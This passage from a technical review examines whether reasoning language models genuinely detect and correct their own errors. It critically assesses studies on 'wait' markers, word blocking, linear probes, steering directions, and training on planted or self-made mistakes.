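| Model | Corrections found | Prompted by suspicion | Suspicions that fell on a wrong path |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 7B | 731 | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| R1 32B | 680 | 30.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 755 | 23.7% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 622 | 22.2% | 15.8% |

Each model solved 600 problems eight times, and roughly one solution in seven contained a successful correction. Most of these corrections were prompted by evidence. By contrast, six models without reasoning training made only 124 corrections in 28,800 solutions, and 16 of those were prompted by suspicion.

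The last column comes from a separate sample of 80 solutions per model. GPT-5 read the text up to an expression of suspicion and judged whether the model was on a wrong path. On average, it judged the path to be wrong in 24.4% of cases, so about three in four suspicions were about correct reasoning.

These figures don't show whether the models' doubts track errors, because they don't include how often the models were on a wrong path overall. If the models were on one a quarter of the time, doubts placed at random would be right about 25% of the time. The missing base rate also makes models hard to compare. Kim and colleagues note that the figure does not improve with model size, but larger models probably take fewer wrong paths, which would lower the figure even if their judgment were better.

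The counts of corrections also leave out failures. GPT-5 looked for corrections only in solutions that ended with the right answer, so the counts exclude cases where a model doubted a right answer and changed it to a wrong one. In one experiment, the researchers cut off wrong solutions and inserted cues such as "Wait, is that correct?" About 15% of those solutions then ended correctly. This result also leaves out the harm doubt can do, because the researchers did not insert the cues into right solutions, where Theron found that doubt caused losses.

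The paper also reports that R1 models wrote words of doubt, such as "wait" and "perhaps", more often on harder problems, and that smaller models wrote them more often than larger ones. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote "wait" 75% more often than the 14-billion-parameter one.

### Shallow and deeper checks

The content of a check may matter more than whether a model makes one. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted the paragraphs of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into 17 categories. Human experts labeled 9,841 paragraphs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled another 267,693. The categories separate checking for errors, explaining why something failed, and changing strategy.

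Most of DeepSeek-R1's reflection consisted of checking. In a less common case, it found that its triangle had an area of 81, although the problem gave part of that triangle an area of 288. It traced the error to coordinates it had taken from code meant only for drawing the figure, and started over.

Checking their work after reaching an answer improved the models' results very little. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ-32B corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

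The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They removed the text after that answer and prompted the model, with examples, to look for the cause, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. This corrected 43 of the 62 answers. The prompt evidently helped, but some of the models might also have succeeded on a second attempt without it, and the test again included only wrong answers.

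The finding that deeper reflection is rare depends on labels that are less reliable than the rest, because Gemini agreed less with the experts on uncommon categories, including explanations of failure. In the newer MiniMax-M2, unlike in the earlier models, checking was more common in right solutions than in wrong ones.

### Preventing models from writing "wait"

Tests of whether revision helps that block words such as "wait" have given conflicting results. In *Oops, Wait*, blocking "wait", "alternatively" and other words associated with wrong solutions lowered the average score of the 32-billion-parameter R1 model from 81.0% to 77.3%. QwQ-32B, with its own list of blocked words, fell from 74.7% to 70.1%. Kim's group blocked nine words of doubt in two R1 models and found losses of around 10%.

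By contrast, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, blocked a longer list in QwQ-32B with little loss of accuracy. The model's score rose from 91.25% to 95.5% on AMC 2023, fell from 73.3% to 71.3% on AIME 2024 and rose from 66.7% to 68.0% on AIME 2025. Its solutions became 16% to 31% shorter. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so changes of one or two points in those scores mean little.

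Blocking certain words does not reliably stop a model from checking its work. Kim and colleagues found that their models sometimes wrote "hold on" or "no" instead, and Wang, Feng and colleagues found that self-reflection continued. These experiments therefore test the effect of those words, and only indirectly the effect of revision.

### Comparison with planted-error tests

Both kinds of study suggest that much of the doubt models express is about correct work. In both, models also rarely recovered from their own mistakes on problems they found hard. The models in Phan and colleagues' study recovered from between 5% and 11% of their own wrong conclusions, and the minimum figures for AIME 2025 are in a similar range.

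Two studies seem to disagree about how well reasoning models correct mistakes. Most of the models that von Recum and colleagues tested recovered from nearly every wrong step, while Kang's group found that few reflections corrected anything. The results differ partly because von Recum's group used only problems that the models had already solved.

Timing probably matters too. When a model gives a wrong first answer, it has already missed the mistake in every check it made, whereas it still has its usual chances to notice a newly planted error. Kim's group counted corrections made at any point in a solution and found them fairly common, so counting only those made after the first answer probably underestimates how often models correct themselves.

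Observational studies also miss many silent recoveries, which were the most common outcome in Jia and Mu's test. The program that searched for reasoning shifts required a cue phrase, and GPT-5 looked for solutions in which the model recognized its error.

Finally, natural corrections are often too rare to support firm conclusions. DeepSeek-R1-0528's gain of 0.4 points on AIME 2025 amounts to about four of 960 solutions, covering only 30 problems. If a model corrects none of 30 wrong answers, its true correction rate could still be as high as 10%. Among the models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct made only ten corrections, two of them from suspicion. The 95% interval for that 20% share runs from about 3% to 56%, which includes the figures for all four reasoning models.

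## Evidence from inside the model

When a model continues past a mistake, its text does not show whether it missed the mistake or noticed it and continued anyway. Researchers have therefore examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes for every token at each layer. A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of activations to predict something, such as whether the last step was wrong. If the probe predicts well on new text, the activations contain that information, although the model may not use it. Steering adds a chosen pattern of numbers, called a direction, to the activations while the model writes. If the text then changes in the expected way, the direction influences that behavior, as the role direction did in Tsui's experiment.

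These tools address two separate questions: whether a model represents its errors, and whether that representation makes it revise.

### A direction that makes a model write "Wait"

One researcher spent a weekend looking for an error signal in the 7-billion-parameter R1 model. The researcher cut the model's solutions to competition problems about halfway through, at the end of a sentence or line, and made a copy of each with its last number changed. The researcher then measured how much the model's scores for "Wait", "But", "Actually" and similar words as the next token differed between the two versions. Raising one word's score by 3, with all other scores unchanged, multiplies its odds by e³, or about 20.

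The researcher subtracted the average layer 20 activations in the unaltered chains from those in the altered ones to get a single direction. Copying only the value along this direction from the altered chains into the unaltered ones reproduced most of the difference in scores. The model began to correct text that contained no mistake when the researcher held the value high, and continued past mistakes when it was held low, even the claim that the capital of France is Tokyo.

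The direction raises the score of "Wait" directly, but most of its effect passes through later layers. The direction's value was already higher at the changed number, before the model could comment on it. In the unaltered chains that the researcher inspected, the value was highest at a clear error that the model never corrected.

This is good evidence that the direction influences revision, but weaker evidence that it represents error. The researcher kept only about 21,000 of some 49,000 pairs, those in which the scores rose by more than 3 on average. The direction therefore comes from mistakes the model was already likely to question. The discarded pairs might have shown how often a mistake leaves no trace along this direction.

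The direction could represent how improbable the text is rather than whether it is wrong, because a changed number is also improbable and the comparison chains were unaltered. The researcher did not measure how often the direction's value is high at correct steps. A single uncorrected error also doesn't show how often the model detects a mistake without mentioning it in its output.

### Reading an arithmetic error before the model writes it

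Some mistakes can be detected in a model's activations before they appear in its text. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model, sums of two three-digit numbers and read its activations at the equals sign. They trained one set of probes to predict the first digit the model was about to write and another to predict the first digit of the right answer. The best probes of both kinds were more than 90% accurate in the late layers, although half of the model's answers were wrong.

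A probe might get the right answer by doing the addition itself. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5, which could already read the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. The sum became readable only in much later layers, so the model must have done most of the addition in between.

Most detectors trained to predict whether the model's first digit would be right were over 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained on bare sums also worked on addition steps within word problems, with about 85% accuracy.

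Acting on the detector's warnings achieved much less. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones among 685 steps from word problems. After each flagged step, the researchers inserted a remark such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the calculation. With the best wordings, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%). Four of the five wordings left all 22 correct steps unchanged, though with so few cases the true rate of damage could still be over 10%.

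A probe could often recover the first digit of the right answer from Gemma's activations, yet the model's second attempt usually failed. Sun and colleagues suggest that the information in the activations is partial and noisy, and that the model cannot fully decode it. Repeating the calculation would not fix that. Similarly, when researchers told models where their mistakes were, most of the answers stayed wrong.

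The experiment provides little evidence about whether a model notices an error after making it. The probes use activations from just before the answer, so they predict a mistake before the model makes it. For the model to revise later, some trace of the problem would have to persist in the tokens that follow, which Sun and colleagues did not examine.

### Error or difficulty

A probe that predicts failure may only be detecting that a problem is hard. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a whole solution to a competition problem was wrong. For the chat model Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC was 0.95. The models' stated confidence barely differed, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models internally detect their errors while expressing confidence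 in the wrong solutions.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 using only the first step of a solution. This early signal is more likely to reflect how hard the problem is for the model, because a signal that comes before a mistake can't be a detection of it. Yuan and colleagues instead interpret the result as early awareness.

Comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem tests whether the probe's scores reflect only the problem's difficulty. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe gave wrong solutions an average error score of 0.48 and right ones 0.28, so difficulty does not fully explain the scores. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.45. In the 7-billion-parameter R1 model, the only reasoning model tested, right solutions scored higher than wrong ones, but the difference was not significant and only 14 problems could be compared. The probe's overall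 AUROC of 0.85 on that model may therefore mostly reflect problem difficulty.

Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the signal to improve the models' answers. Steering away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most four percentage points. Asking a model to retry only the solutions that were wrong raised accuracy by one point. In the harshest test, they blended activations from a correct solution into a new attempt, and Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 65% to zero. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

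The blending test can't support that conclusion. An activation carries information about the text at its position, so blending it into a different text would probably disrupt the model whether or not the error signal has any effect. In the same tests, subtracting the error direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33% to 47%. These percentages fit a sample of 15 problems, so the rise amounts to two problems, which is too few to show an effect or rule one out.

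### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues took 1,000 school problems that a model had solved both normally and when a planted error was followed by wrong thinking. For each problem, they averaged the activations over the final answer in both cases and subtracted the normal average from the one after wrong thinking. They call the mean of these differences the critique vector. Since both answers were right, they reasoned, the difference should represent the model's detection and repair of the error.

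The words closest to the vector fit this interpretation. They include "Wait", "however" and "but" for the 32-billion-parameter R1 model, and "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually" for Qwen3-4B.

Adding the vector also made the four models better at locating errors in finished solutions, raising their overall accuracy on ProcessBench by 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points. Subtracting it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.2 points. Phan and colleagues also tried steering with the model's internal representation of the word "wrong", but this had no consistent effect. The vector had a larger effect on recovery from planted errors. Qwen3-4B reached the right answer on 77% of the altered GSM8K problems without steering, nearly 90% with the vector added, and slightly over 50% with it subtracted.

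At least part of the improvement in locating errors may come from the models rejecting solutions more readily. On ProcessBench, adding the vector raised the share of errors the models caught by about 5 points, but in a few cases they also rejected more correct solutions. Rejecting more solutions can by itself raise the overall score of a model that initially accepts too many. Phan and colleagues report accuracy and a combined score, but not d′, which would show whether the models became better at telling incorrect solutions from correct ones.

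The gains on unaltered problems are hard to interpret. Adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on unaltered GSM8K problems from 57.7% to 62.9%, but elsewhere in the paper the same model solves about 96% of GSM8K without steering.

### Detection or corrupted context

A more basic problem is that the recovered answers used to construct the vector all followed corrupted thinking, while the ordinary answers all followed clean thinking. The vector could therefore encode only that the preceding text contains a mistake, or that the answer disagrees with that text, without contributing to the recovery.

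Phan and colleagues tried to rule this out with a probe they had trained to separate recovered answers from ordinary ones. They applied it to cases where the thinking was corrupted and the final answer was also wrong. If the probe responded only to recovery, it should classify almost none of these as recovered. It classified 64% to 68% of them as recovered, compared with about 99% of the real recoveries.

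They read the lower figure as close to the 50% a random classifier would score, and conclude that the probe does not merely detect corruption. But the figure should be compared with how often the probe classifies ordinary answers as recovered, which is presumably very rarely, since it separates the two kinds of answer almost perfectly. Against a baseline near zero, 64% to 68% suggests that corrupted context accounts for much of what the probe detects. The gap between those figures and 99% shows that it also detects something connected with success.

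As a second check, Phan and colleagues trained a new probe to separate recovered from unrecovered answers. All of these answers followed corrupted thinking, which avoids the difference in context. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.86 to 0.96 on MATH-500, so the activations contain information about whether the model recovered.

That information may not be error detection. The new probe also reads the finished answer, when one group of answers is right and the other wrong. It could be responding to whether the answer agrees with the thinking, or to how easy the problem was. Its success also does not validate the vector used for steering, because the probe was trained on a different contrast. A better vector would come from the difference between recovered and unrecovered attempts at the same problem, read before the answer begins.

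### Predicting the outcome without controlling it

Jia and Mu used probes of Gemma-2-9B around the altered step to predict what the model would do next. The best probe for error propagation was 86.2% accurate. The best probe for distinguishing among all three outcomes (silent recovery, explicit revision and error propagation) was 75.3% accurate, only about 8 percentage points better than always guessing the most common outcome.

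An earlier version of the three-way probe had an accuracy of 99.9%, but its labels came from the keyword rule that Jia and Mu later abandoned. Those labels depended so heavily on the type of edit that a probe could reproduce them almost perfectly by recognizing the edit type. With labels from a language model, the accuracy of the same probe on the same activations fell to 75.0%. Against human labels, the probe for silent recovery was correct in 66.7% of 198 cases, compared with 60.6% for a baseline that always predicts silent recovery. The probe was 21 points more accurate than this baseline on MMLU, equally accurate on GSM8K and 6 points less accurate on BIG-Bench Hard.

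The probe could get much of its signal from differences between the datasets. Gemma propagated few errors on GSM8K and many on BIG-Bench Hard, so a probe that recognizes word problems would predict propagation fairly well without detecting an error in any step.

Jia and Mu then steered with the direction that their probe associated with error propagation. In 11,556 continuations, this had no more effect than steering in random directions, and none of 726 silent recoveries turned into another outcome. Steering with eight directions at once had some effect. At the strongest setting, 14 of 57 cases of error propagation changed (24.6%, 95% interval 15% to 37%). That was the best result from many combinations of settings, so the true effect is probably smaller. A second set of eight directions, derived another way, had less effect, which suggests that the change was not due only to the strength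 of the steering.

Gemma may still have a usable error signal despite these failures. The probe was trained to predict the outcome, which also depends on the problem's difficulty and on whether the model needs the altered step. A direction can predict such an outcome well without helping to cause it. The weekend study instead trained on the contrast between altered and unaltered text, and its direction strongly affected revision markers.

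### Signals that exist before reasoning training

If a model already has an internal signal for errors before it learns to revise, reasoning training may only need to connect that signal to words such as "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B and in the R1 model built from it. They use "backtracking" to mean leaving one line of reasoning to try another.

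Ward and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the backtracking sentences in 300 reasoning traces. They ran both models over the traces and averaged each model's activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before these sentences, usually at the start of the previous sentence. They then subtracted the overall average to get a direction for each model. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

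Adding either direction to the R1 model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding either to the base model did not. The direction from the base model does not itself point toward "Wait" or "But", so it seems to represent something earlier in the process. Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning training repurposed a representation that the base model already had. Random noise also made the R1 model write "Wait" somewhat more often, though much less than the direction did, so some of these markers may be a response to any disturbance.

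It is unknown what the direction represents. In a shorter summary of the work, Ward and colleagues report testing whether it represents something like uncertainty, with no clear result. The direction is also a poor probe for backtracking, because its value is high through much of the text, including places where no backtracking follows, and is sometimes low where backtracking occurs. The labels marked where the model changed course, not where it had made a mistake, so the direction could just as easily represent a dead end or the end of a subproblem as an error.

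*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a different test, using Qwen2.5-1.5B. This base model reconsidered its work in 0.6% of its solutions to MATH-500. When the researchers gave it reasoning by the R1 version of the same model, up to the point where that version had written "wait", it reconsidered in 18.6% of cases. The base model may have recognized the same problem in the reasoning, or it may have continued the conversational style of the text.

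Zhu and colleagues also compared activations just before "wait" with activations at the same kinds of token, such as periods, where no reconsideration followed. The two groups of activations separated in both the base model and the R1 model. Steering each model along the difference between the groups changed how often it reflected. This conflicts with Ward and colleagues' finding that their base model never backtracked, though the two teams used different models and steering directions. Neither team recorded whether the text before "wait" contained a mistake.

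Even the word "wait" probably has more than one internal source. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) identified a small set of features in the same R1 model that make the word more or less likely. Changing these features had different effects, leading the model to restart, recall earlier knowledge, express uncertainty or double-check, and only some of these behaviours require an error.

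Injected errors give more direct evidence about what was there before reinforcement learning. The d′ and c that Kou and colleagues report for the base version of OLMo-3 imply that a revision marker followed about 57% of the prefixes with an error and 35% of the correct ones. So the base model already responded to errors before reinforcement learning raised the rates to 78% and 38%. However, it had seen reasoning traces late in its initial training, and may have learned to produce revision markers after errors then. The rates also can't show whether reinforcement learning improved the model's detection of errors or only made it more likely to produce a marker after detecting one. Running the same error probe on both versions of the model could distinguish these possibilities.

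### What a causal test would need

To show that an internal error signal causes revision, an experimenter would have to remove the signal and measure revision after both planted errors and harmless changes. If the signal is specific to errors, removing it should lower the revision rate after errors to the rate after harmless changes, without changing the latter. The figures below are invented.

| What the experimenter removes | Revises after planted errors | Revises after harmless changes | d′ |
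|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 15% | 1.3 |
| A signal specific to errors | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| A general readiness to revise | 25.9% | 2.6% | 1.3 |

In the last row, the rate after errors has fallen by more than half, and the difference between the two rates has shrunk from 45 points to 23. But d′ has not changed, so the model still distinguishes errors from correct text as well as before and only objects less often. Someone testing only with planted errors would mistake this for success.

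Removing the signal by setting it to zero could push the activations outside their normal range, and it would also suppress false alarms caused by ordinary fluctuations in the signal. A cleaner method is to replace the signal's value after a planted error with its value at the same place in the harmless copy. For the false-alarm rate, the experimenter would swap values between two different harmless copies. The weekend study similarly exchanged values between altered and unaltered chains, but it included no harmless changes and mainly measured the scores of a few words instead of completed revisions.

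*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model responds to both its wrong and its right answers, though on factual questions without a chain of thought. When Gemma 3 27B was shown its own answers and judged whether they were right, it rejected 32% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. On a sample of 1,000 questions, the researchers replaced the representations of the answer's tokens with averages, and d′, a measure of how well the model distinguished right answers from wrong ones, fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activation at only the line break just after the answer brought d′ back to 0.89.

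Their results include two warnings for anyone running such a test on reasoning. First, a probe can succeed at a position that has no influence on the behavior. At some positions after the line break, probes could still predict the model's verdict, but restoring the activations there had no effect. Second, a steering or removal experiment that finds no effect may have missed another copy of the signal. Removing the activation at the line break alone had no effect, because the last token of the answer carried the same information. At layer 27, removing the last token's activation left a d′ of 0.82, and removing both left 0.31.

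Kumaran and colleagues did not isolate an error signal, because restoring a whole activation also restores information about the answer itself. They also asked their model directly whether it was right, whereas a reasoning model has to stop without being asked. They suggest that reasoning models use the same signal to trigger backtracking. A test of this would compare errors with matched harmless changes inside a chain of thought. It would include errors the model made itself and keep pairs even when the model failed to react.

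## What training on mistakes changes

Training a model to correct planted errors may do little to help it correct the errors it makes on its own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. The models learned to work through four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles step by step. For each model and task, one version was trained only on correct solutions, and the other on a mixture in which one solution in five contained one to four planted errors, each followed by a correction.

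The idea of training on mistakes comes from robotics. A driving system trained only on perfect driving drifted toward the edge of its lane, and its developers fixed this by shifting the camera's view at random and training the system to steer back.

In Wu and colleagues' multiplication example, one step should read 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252, but the version with the planted error gives 106,252. The next line is "Ah! I made a mistake", followed by the correct sum. They left the wrong step out of the loss (the quantity that training reduces), so the model had the mistake in its input but was not trained to produce it.

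With training on mistakes, accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5%. After training on correct solutions, Qwen already solved 92% of the problems, while Llama solved only 2%. On Sudoku, accuracy rose by roughly 10% for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. If the 10% means percentage points, the Sudoku gain is more than four standard errors on 1,000 test problems, although the researchers seem to have trained each version only once.

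They then ran a continuation test on the error-trained models. Some of the mistakes in the test were planted, and others were made by the version of the model trained on correct solutions. A model counted as recognizing a mistake if its next line was "Ah! I made a mistake", and as correcting it if the line after that was right.

On multiplication, Qwen recognized every planted error and corrected 99% of them, but it recognized only 78% of natural errors and corrected 40%. Gemma recognized 83% of planted multiplication errors and 20% of natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen recognized 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones, so correction can't fully explain its gain in accuracy on that task.

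Wu and colleagues did not measure false alarms, so d′ is unknown for either kind of error. But the same model faced both kinds. If its false-alarm rate was the same in both cases, that rate cancels out of the difference:

d′(planted) − d′(natural) = z(H planted) − z(H natural).

This is about 3.0 for Qwen on Sudoku (z(0.94) − z(0.08)) and about 1.8 for Gemma on multiplication. Both are large differences in sensitivity.

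Qwen also often recognized a mistake in multiplication without fixing it, which happened in 38% of all cases. It failed to correct natural errors in 60% of cases, and the paper reports that it repeated the original error in 25% of those failures, or about 15% of all cases. Qwen therefore repeated the mistake in about four in ten of the cases where it recognized but did not correct it. This doesn't fit the paper's statement elsewhere that models in this position "almost always" repeat the original step.

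### Whether the errors have to be the model's own

The planted errors looked much like the natural ones. Wu and colleagues collected 100 solutions with natural errors and had their program generate 10,000 planted errors at the place where each solution went wrong. These included the exact natural error in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama. They conclude that a model has to learn from the mistakes it makes in context, and that covering the right kinds of error is not enough. They think this helps explain why reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own outputs, has worked so well.

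The coverage test does not account for where errors occur. The program planted errors at random steps, most of which the model could do correctly. Natural errors occur where the model's calculation goes wrong, so a model that checks such a step by redoing it may get the same wrong result and miss the error. This would produce the same drop in recognition, and training on the model's own errors might not fix it. Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku partly because its moves are easier to check than to find, and the drop was just as large there, which counts against this explanation. However, half of their planted Sudoku errors were moves that the position did not yet force, and these are harder to spot than a repeated digit.

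The study also lacks the comparison needed to support its conclusion. It includes no model trained by reinforcement learning on these tasks, and none trained on natural errors followed by corrections. The researchers say that training on natural errors would require a good enough checker, but they already had one for multiplication and Sudoku.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, trained a model on its own failures. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model and 2,147 problems that it solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning provides little training signal on such problems because nearly every attempt earns the same reward. For each problem, they took the opening of one failed attempt and had the model practice continuing from it. In one version they chose the length of the opening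 so that the model succeeded about half the time, and in another they always kept half of the failed attempt.

They tested the models on 131 competition problems, starting either from scratch or from the first 30% of one of the model's own solutions.

| Training | From scratch | After a wrong opening | After a correct opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
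| The same easy problems, from scratch | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Medium-difficulty problems, from scratch | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failed openings, length adjusted | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Failed openings, always half | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

Training on failed openings made the models better at recovering from wrong openings but worse at using correct ones. In the original model, a wrong opening lowered the score by 12.0 points and a correct one raised it by 20.0. In the version with adjusted lengths, these effects shrank by 46% and 40%, to 6.5 and 12.1 points, so this version seems mostly to rely less on whatever it has already written. In the other version, the harm from wrong openings fell by 72% and the benefit of correct ones by 38%, so the change was more specific to errors.

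Each model continued from its own failed attempts, which complicates the comparison. If the retrained models tend to go wrong later in a solution, the first 30% of their failed attempts may contain fewer mistakes. The scores also measure only whether the answer is right, so they include silent recoveries.

Supervised training on a model's own failures is less well supported. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) kept the first half of each failed solution from two R1 models, sampled new endings and trained the models on the endings that reached the right answer. Like Wu and colleagues, they left the faulty part out of the loss. This training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025 from 30.0% to 37.5%, while training on the same number of ordinary correct solutions raised it to 34.7%.

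The retrained model also wrote "I was wrong" 88 times on one test set, compared with 60 for the model trained on ordinary solutions. But these counts don't show whether the phrase followed a mistake. Some training examples may not contain a mistake, since a solution can be correct for its first half and fail later.

### A theoretical case for reinforcement learning

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, offer a mathematical reason why reinforcement learning might teach revision when imitation does not. They divide a model's behavior into writing an answer and deciding whether to keep it or try again. They argue that a reward for the final result trains both equally, while imitation puts nearly all its weight on the answer, which may take hundreds of tokens when the decision takes only a few. They cite as evidence the fine-tuning experiment by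 Kang's group, in which a larger share of corrective solutions did not make models correct more often.

The difference in length doesn't separate the two methods, because long answers contribute more terms than short decisions in both. In the simple form of reinforcement learning that the paper analyzes, every token in a solution gets the same weight, A, which depends on how good the result was. In ordinary imitation, every token gets a weight of 1. The methods differ in that reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts and can push the model away from the bad ones, which is closer to the explanation Wu and colleagues give.

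### Corrections in the pretraining data

Plain imitation can work when the corrections are in the training data from the start. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained models from scratch on computer-generated word problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in a school. Each step defines one quantity in terms of earlier ones. The arithmetic is simple and done modulo 23, so 17 + 13 is 7. The usual mistake is to start calculating a quantity before the quantities it depends on are known.

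The researchers planted this mistake. At the start of a step, the solution names a quantity that can't yet be calculated, and a special marker then cancels that quantity. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. The table shows accuracy on problems that needed 23, with the question placed after the description.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 77.7% |
| Planted errors, 5% rate | 83.9% |
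| Planted errors, 10% rate | 90.6% |
| Planted errors, 20% rate | 91.6% |
| Planted errors, 50% rate | 93.6% |

All five models trained on the same amount of text, so those given more errors trained on fewer problems. Leaving the errors out of the loss made little difference. The models did not learn to make mistakes all the time. At the 20% error rate, they canceled fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average.

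Adding the corrections after pretraining was much less effective. Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on correct solutions and fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on data with a 20% error rate. Its accuracy ranged from 63% to about 79% depending on the settings, and the best result was barely higher than before fine-tuning. Retraining all the parameters on as much text as in pretraining raised accuracy to 88.3%.

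The model pretrained on correct solutions could already detect many errors. A lightly trained probe on its activations predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be calculated, but it caught only about 60% of the model's own mistakes. Wu and colleagues also found near-perfect detection in general and much weaker detection of natural mistakes. Having the model rewrite the steps that the probe flagged raised the model's accuracy only from 78% to 80%.

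Ye and colleagues conclude that correction is a separate skill from detection and that models should learn it in pretraining. They never gave the models planted errors to continue from, so their results don't fully establish that the gain comes from correcting errors. Another result suggests that some of the gain may have a different source. In one variant of the training data, the canceled step came from later in the solution and was sometimes valid at that point. At the 20% rate, this raised accuracy to 91.0%, almost as much as real errors did. The canceled steps may have taught the models the right order of work, so that they made fewer mistakes to correct. At the 50% rate, accuracy with these false errors fell to 61.1%.

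### Why the two experiments disagree

Ye and colleagues got their large gains from pretraining, while Wu and colleagues fine-tuned finished models. The amount of training may matter more than the timing, because large-scale retraining also worked for Ye and colleagues. Wu and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps of four solutions each, which implies about 20,000 planted errors, although they report about 100,000.

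The share of steps with errors was also lower. One solution in five contained errors, with an average of 2.5 each, or half an error per solution overall. The printed multiplication has seven steps and the printed Sudokus have 12, so roughly 7% of multiplication steps and 4% of Sudoku steps had errors. At a 5% rate, Ye and colleagues gained six points on the problems in the table but only half a point when the question came before the description.

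The type of error may also matter. A model only has to look back at what it has calculated to notice that a quantity isn't ready, and it can correct the mistake by naming another quantity. It usually has to redo a sum to notice that the result is wrong. Sudoku moves made too early resemble the backpack errors more than wrong sums do, and Wu and colleagues found their larger gains in Sudoku.

The two groups also measured different things. Ye and colleagues scored answers to problems longer than any in training, because on shorter ones even the model trained without planted errors was right at least 99% of the time. Wu and colleagues tested on problems like those in training and also checked whether the model corrected a particular mistake. Ye and colleagues' models might also do badly on that check. Nobody appears to have tested the effect of each difference separately.

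### Recovery during ordinary pretraining

A model can learn to recover from planted errors without special training on corrections. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at Essential AI tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. Larger models wrote chains of thought with small mistakes that led to wrong answers, on six sets of questions about mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. The researchers added "Wait," to the end of each chain and had the checkpoint continue.

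One early checkpoint wrote, "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8." Later and larger checkpoints recovered more often. Across the six sets, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of pretraining compute averaged 0.76, ranging from 0.70 to 0.84.

Such a correlation is weak evidence of error detection, because more pretraining also makes a model better at solving the problems from scratch. Comparing explicit and silent recovery is more informative. On the two sets of school word problems, explicit recovery rose with compute (a correlation of 0.86), while silent recovery did not (0.01 and −0.01). If the checkpoints had only become better at ignoring the faulty chain, silent recovery should have risen too.

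The experimenters supplied the "Wait," however, and on one set of word problems they measured what it did. They compared it with no prompt at all and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with "Wait," alone was close to

e × B + (1 − e) × A,

where e is how often the model explicitly pointed out an error after "Wait,", B is its accuracy when told that there was a mistake, and A is its rate of silent recovery with no prompt. For example, if e is 40%, B is 60% and A is 10%, accuracy with "Wait," would be 30%. So when "Wait," led a checkpoint to say that something was wrong, it did about as well as if the experimenters had told it so. When it didn't, the word was of little use.

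The experimenters chose the prompt, so its effect on accuracy is causal. It is less certain that explicit revision produces the effect, because the checkpoints may have pointed out errors mainly in easier problems. All the chains were wrong, so the test cannot measure a false-alarm rate.

This matters most for the models' own errors. The researchers also gave each checkpoint its own wrong solutions, using only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had failed. With more pretraining, the checkpoints pointed out their mistakes more often, with an average correlation of about 0.72, but the correlation between pretraining and accuracy in correcting them averaged only 0.36.

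The finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model rarely writes "wait" on its own. Kou and colleagues found 0.16 uses per thousand tokens, compared with 4.94 in the OLMo-3 base model. OLMo-2 seems to have had some ability to revise but little tendency to do so unprompted.

### What reinforcement learning adds

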